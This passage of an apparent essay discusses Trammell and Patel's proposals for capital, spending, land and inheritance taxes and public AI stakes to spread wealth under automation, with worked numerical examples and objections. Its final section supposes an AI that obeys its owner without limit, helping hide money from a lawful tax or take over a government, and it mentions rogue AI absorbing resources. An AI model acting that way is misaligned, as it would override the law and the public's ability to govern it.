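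Trammell and Patel hope that AI will help governments monitor one another and make binding commitments, but they call it a tenuous hope. A worldwide tax would also have to start before any tax haven grew too large to punish.

Rulers with robot armies may not need popular support either. Trammell and Patel answer that people can have power because others need their work, or because they can cause a lot of destruction. Advanced technology might give many people the second kind of power, for example by making it easier to engineer a virus. They don't want anyone to be able to bring down the world, but they think a society could deliberately keep power spread widely enough to give everyone a say. They compare this to people going to the gym now that work no longer keeps them fit.

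A commenter on the essay objected that biological weapons endanger people more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. The commenter added that if ordinary people could threaten the state with such weapons, it would have a reason to control them more tightly or to have fewer of them. This objection seems right about threats of violence. It doesn't apply to Trammell and Patel's main proposal, which is to spread power by giving people capital, but somebody still has to enforce people's ownership of that capital.

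### Taxing capital, spending or land

Trammell and Patel recommend a global tax on capital, with much higher rates on larger fortunes. A flat tax on spending would be less disruptive, but they argue it wouldn't be enough.

The two owners from the earlier example each earn 20% a year, and the first saves 90% of the return while the second saves 50%. Suppose the government takes half of what each spends and divides the money equally between them, and they spend what they receive.

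| After 50 years | First owner | Second owner |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 8,103 | 148 |
| Yearly spending without the tax | 162 | 15 |
| Yearly spending with the tax | 125 | 52 |

The tax reduces the gap in spending from about 11:1 to 2.4:1, but the first owner still has 98% of the capital. The tax is the same whether people spend now or later, so it gives them no reason to save less, and their fortunes grow at the same rates as before. This makes the tax efficient, but it doesn't stop wealth from concentrating. Trammell and Patel conclude that anyone who dislikes unequal wealth for political reasons needs a tax that takes a larger proportion of larger fortunes.

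Tom Holden argued the opposite on the social network X, saying that a tax on consumption could equalize what people have after tax. Trammell and Patel conceded this in a footnote, but added that such a tax would slow growth about as much as redistributing capital would. That claim fits a progressive consumption tax better than a flat one. They also worry that governments couldn't commit to a progressive version, and that rich people would wait to spend until rates were low.

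A capital tax changes who owns the machines. Suppose the government takes 5% of each owner's capital every year and divides it equally between them, and both keep what they receive invested. The first owner's share levels off at about 78% instead of approaching 100%, and a higher rate on the larger fortune would lower it further. But the tax moves capital from the first owner, who saves 90% of the return, to the second, who saves half, so long-run growth falls from 18% a year to about 16.2%, even if neither changes their habits. After fifty years of slower growth, the economy would be about 40% as large as it would have been without the tax. Trammell and Patel think anyone who wants to limit inequality should accept that loss.

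Taxing inheritances might slow growth less. About half of what people leave is reportedly money they had expected to spend before they died, so taxing it shouldn't discourage saving much. Governments could use the revenue to give every newborn some capital, including those who would otherwise start with nothing. The tax would raise less if rich people stopped dying, because there would be fewer inheritances to tax.

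They also suggest requiring rich people to spend a minimum amount, as American foundations must, which is in effect a 100% tax on saving above a limit. If the first owner had to spend half the return, both fortunes would grow at 10% and stay equal.

Land and other natural resources seem better to tax, because owners can't move them abroad and a tax doesn't reduce their supply. But they generate only about 5% of the world's income, and a tax can't raise more than that, since nobody would want to own land that cost more in tax than it brought in. Suppose A, B, C and D own resources in proportion to their wealth and live entirely on capital. If the government took all the income from resources and divided it equally, the Gini coefficient for income would fall only from 0.58 to 0.55. Trammell and Patel expect the 5% share to rise eventually, perhaps towards 100% once solar panels and robot factories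 fill the world, but that may take a long time.

The choice of tax also affects how much humanity keeps relative to AI systems. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) distinguish a first stage, in which people need to work less but still consume most resources, from a second, in which autonomous AI systems absorb a growing part for their own purposes. A tax on capital could reach the resources those systems use, which a tax on human consumption would miss, so it could help keep the rogue AI at 1% as well as redistribute A's fortune. Taxing capital calls for caution, though, because according to Brookings' *Future tax policy*, a tax on AI can support or undermine innovation depending on whether governments tax AI services when people consume them or the capital behind them.

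### Who would pay a capital tax

Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying a tax on capital as long as they still earned wages. Suppose savers want 3% a year after tax. If the government takes 40% of capital income, machines have to earn 5% before tax. Savers fund fewer machines until scarcity raises the return to 5%. Workers then have less equipment and produce less, so their wages fall.

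Workers can lose more in wages than the tax raises. In a simple model where σ is 1 and machines don't wear out, suppose that without the tax an output of 100 gives workers 60 and owners 40. With the tax, wages fall to about 43 and the government collects about 11, so even if workers receive all the revenue, they end up with about 54 instead of 60.

If every country charged the same tax, owners couldn't escape it by moving their capital to a haven, but they could still spend their money instead of saving it. Albrecht thinks the two parts of Trammell and Patel's case conflict, because the responsive saving that lets capital grow explosively also lets owners escape the tax.

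This objection is serious for the transition, but it is weaker if, as Albrecht expects, processors lose 30% of their value every year and owners can deduct the loss from their taxable income. The total return owners need then rises only from 33% to 35%, and wages in the same model fall by about 4%.

Albrecht extends the objection to full automation, where it mostly fails. If robots can build robots without workers, the return depends on how quickly they copy themselves, and having fewer robots doesn't make them copy any faster. Suppose they earn 20% a year and the government takes 5% of all capital annually. Owners still earn 15%, far more than the 3% they want in return for waiting to spend. They have no workers to pass the tax on to, so A pays it, though the economy grows more slowly. A government might therefore do better to rely on other taxes while most people still live on wages and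 raise taxes on capital as wages disappear. But people also lose political leverage as wages disappear, which makes this harder.

### Insurance, open investment and public stakes

Governments can also try to spread ownership or income before machines take over. Some proposals help people keep what they have, and others redistribute it.

| Proposal | Who gains a share | Who loses one | How a loyal AI could help an owner resist |
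|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance against robots taking most jobs | Insured workers, if it happens | The people who sold the insurance | Dispute the claim or hide assets |
| Open Global Investment | Small investors, compared with being shut out | Insiders who would have kept the gains | Favour insiders when running the company |
| Anthropic's fund | The public, through the fund | Anthropic's other shareholders | Little to resist, since the company volunteered |
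| Public stakes of 5% | Citizens, if they receive the income | Shareholders in AI companies | Lobby, or move the company abroad |
| Sanders's 50% stock tax | Everyone in America | Shareholders, including foreign ones | Lobby, move, or keep companies below the threshold |

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed insurance that pays out if robots take most jobs. In the earlier example, C's share of income fell from 22% to 5% when wages disappeared. If everyone thinks this has a 10% chance of happening, a fair contract would charge C 1 unit for a claim to 10 units of capital if it does. A might gladly sell this contract, since A would owe the payment only if wages disappeared, which would also make A richer. Such insurance helps people keep the share of income they already have, which is the aim under the individual reading, but it doesn't help anyone who can't afford the premium. C also has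 to trust A to pay after C has lost the power to strike, so A should set the assets aside in advance.

Nick Bostrom's Open Global Investment proposal (2025) would spread ownership of the leading AI developers. As Trammell and Patel describe it, countries at the frontier would merge their AI efforts into a few huge publicly traded companies, or even one, and regulate them like utilities. C could then invest in AI on the same terms as A, which the individual reading requires. But buying stock at a fair price doesn't change anyone's share of wealth at the time of purchase, and A can buy 17.5 times as much as C, while D can't buy any. The proposal would therefore keep C from falling behind but wouldn't help C catch up. Trammell and Patel suggest milder versions, such as making it easier for companies to go public and letting banks invest small savings more freely.

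Public funds can reach people who have no savings. In 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund for every citizen, "including those not invested in financial markets" (quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). In June, President Trump said the government might take direct stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). By July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

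Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on June 18, 2026 that would go much further, with a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5% annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. If Altman's 5% stakes covered the same companies, they would be worth about $700 billion, and the same dividend would pay about $100 per person.

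The difference would matter even more if AI companies came to own nearly everything. If A, B, C and D were citizens of one country, a 5% public stake in all capital would lower the Gini coefficient for wealth from 0.58 to 0.55, and a 50% stake would lower it to 0.29. But if B lived abroad, B would lose shares and receive no dividend. Sanders's fund would redivide wealth among Americans but would not help countries that own no AI companies.

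A one-time transfer also doesn't keep shares equal afterwards. Suppose the fund starts with half of all capital, earns 20% a year and pays out 5%, so it grows by 15%. If private owners save 90% of their returns, their capital grows by 18%. After 50 years the public share has dropped from 50% to 18%. The fund could keep pace by paying out only 2%, but people who had lost their wages might need the money.

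Albrecht's objection applies only partly here. Taking stock in existing companies can't discourage the investment that built them. But new AI companies that grew large enough would owe the tax too, according to Newsday, so people deciding whether to invest in one would have to allow for losing half the company.

Sanders's bill would also redistribute control. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and could block companies' decisions. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list, and the Senate would confirm them. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* emphasizes how much power this would give so few people. D would receive an equal dividend but could influence the companies only by voting for the politicians who choose the commissioners. If a president captured the commission,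 the bill would have made it easier for a small group to control the leading AI companies.

*Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund in October 2026. Anthropic says the stake will increase as the company grows, so the public's share of the company should rise over time. But Anthropic decides the size of the gift, and voters can't count on other companies to do the same.

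### When the owner's AI is loyal

Strategy-stealing assumes that A's AI will do what A wants, and A may not want to pay. If the four people vote for the fund described at the start of this section, A loses 22.6 units, and C and D together gain 22.8. Both sides have about the same amount at stake, but A has 70 units to spend on the fight, while C has only 4 and D has none.

A's AI could find loopholes, plan a move to a tax haven and write persuasive messages for every voter. C's AI could answer the messages, and the tax office could use an equally capable system to close the loopholes. If these two systems match A's AI, the vote decides the outcome. If A's AI is better, or A can run more copies of it, A may keep the fortune without breaking any law.

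Whether humanity's share can still be divided anew therefore depends heavily on what alignment means in practice. An AI that serves its owner within the law might help A lobby against a tax but would refuse to help A hide money once the tax had passed. An AI that obeyed A without limit would do both, and might help A take over the government that set the tax. Both AIs are aligned with A, and both could protect A's resources from a rogue AI. Only the first leaves the division of humanity's share to politics, and even then A strongly influences the law.
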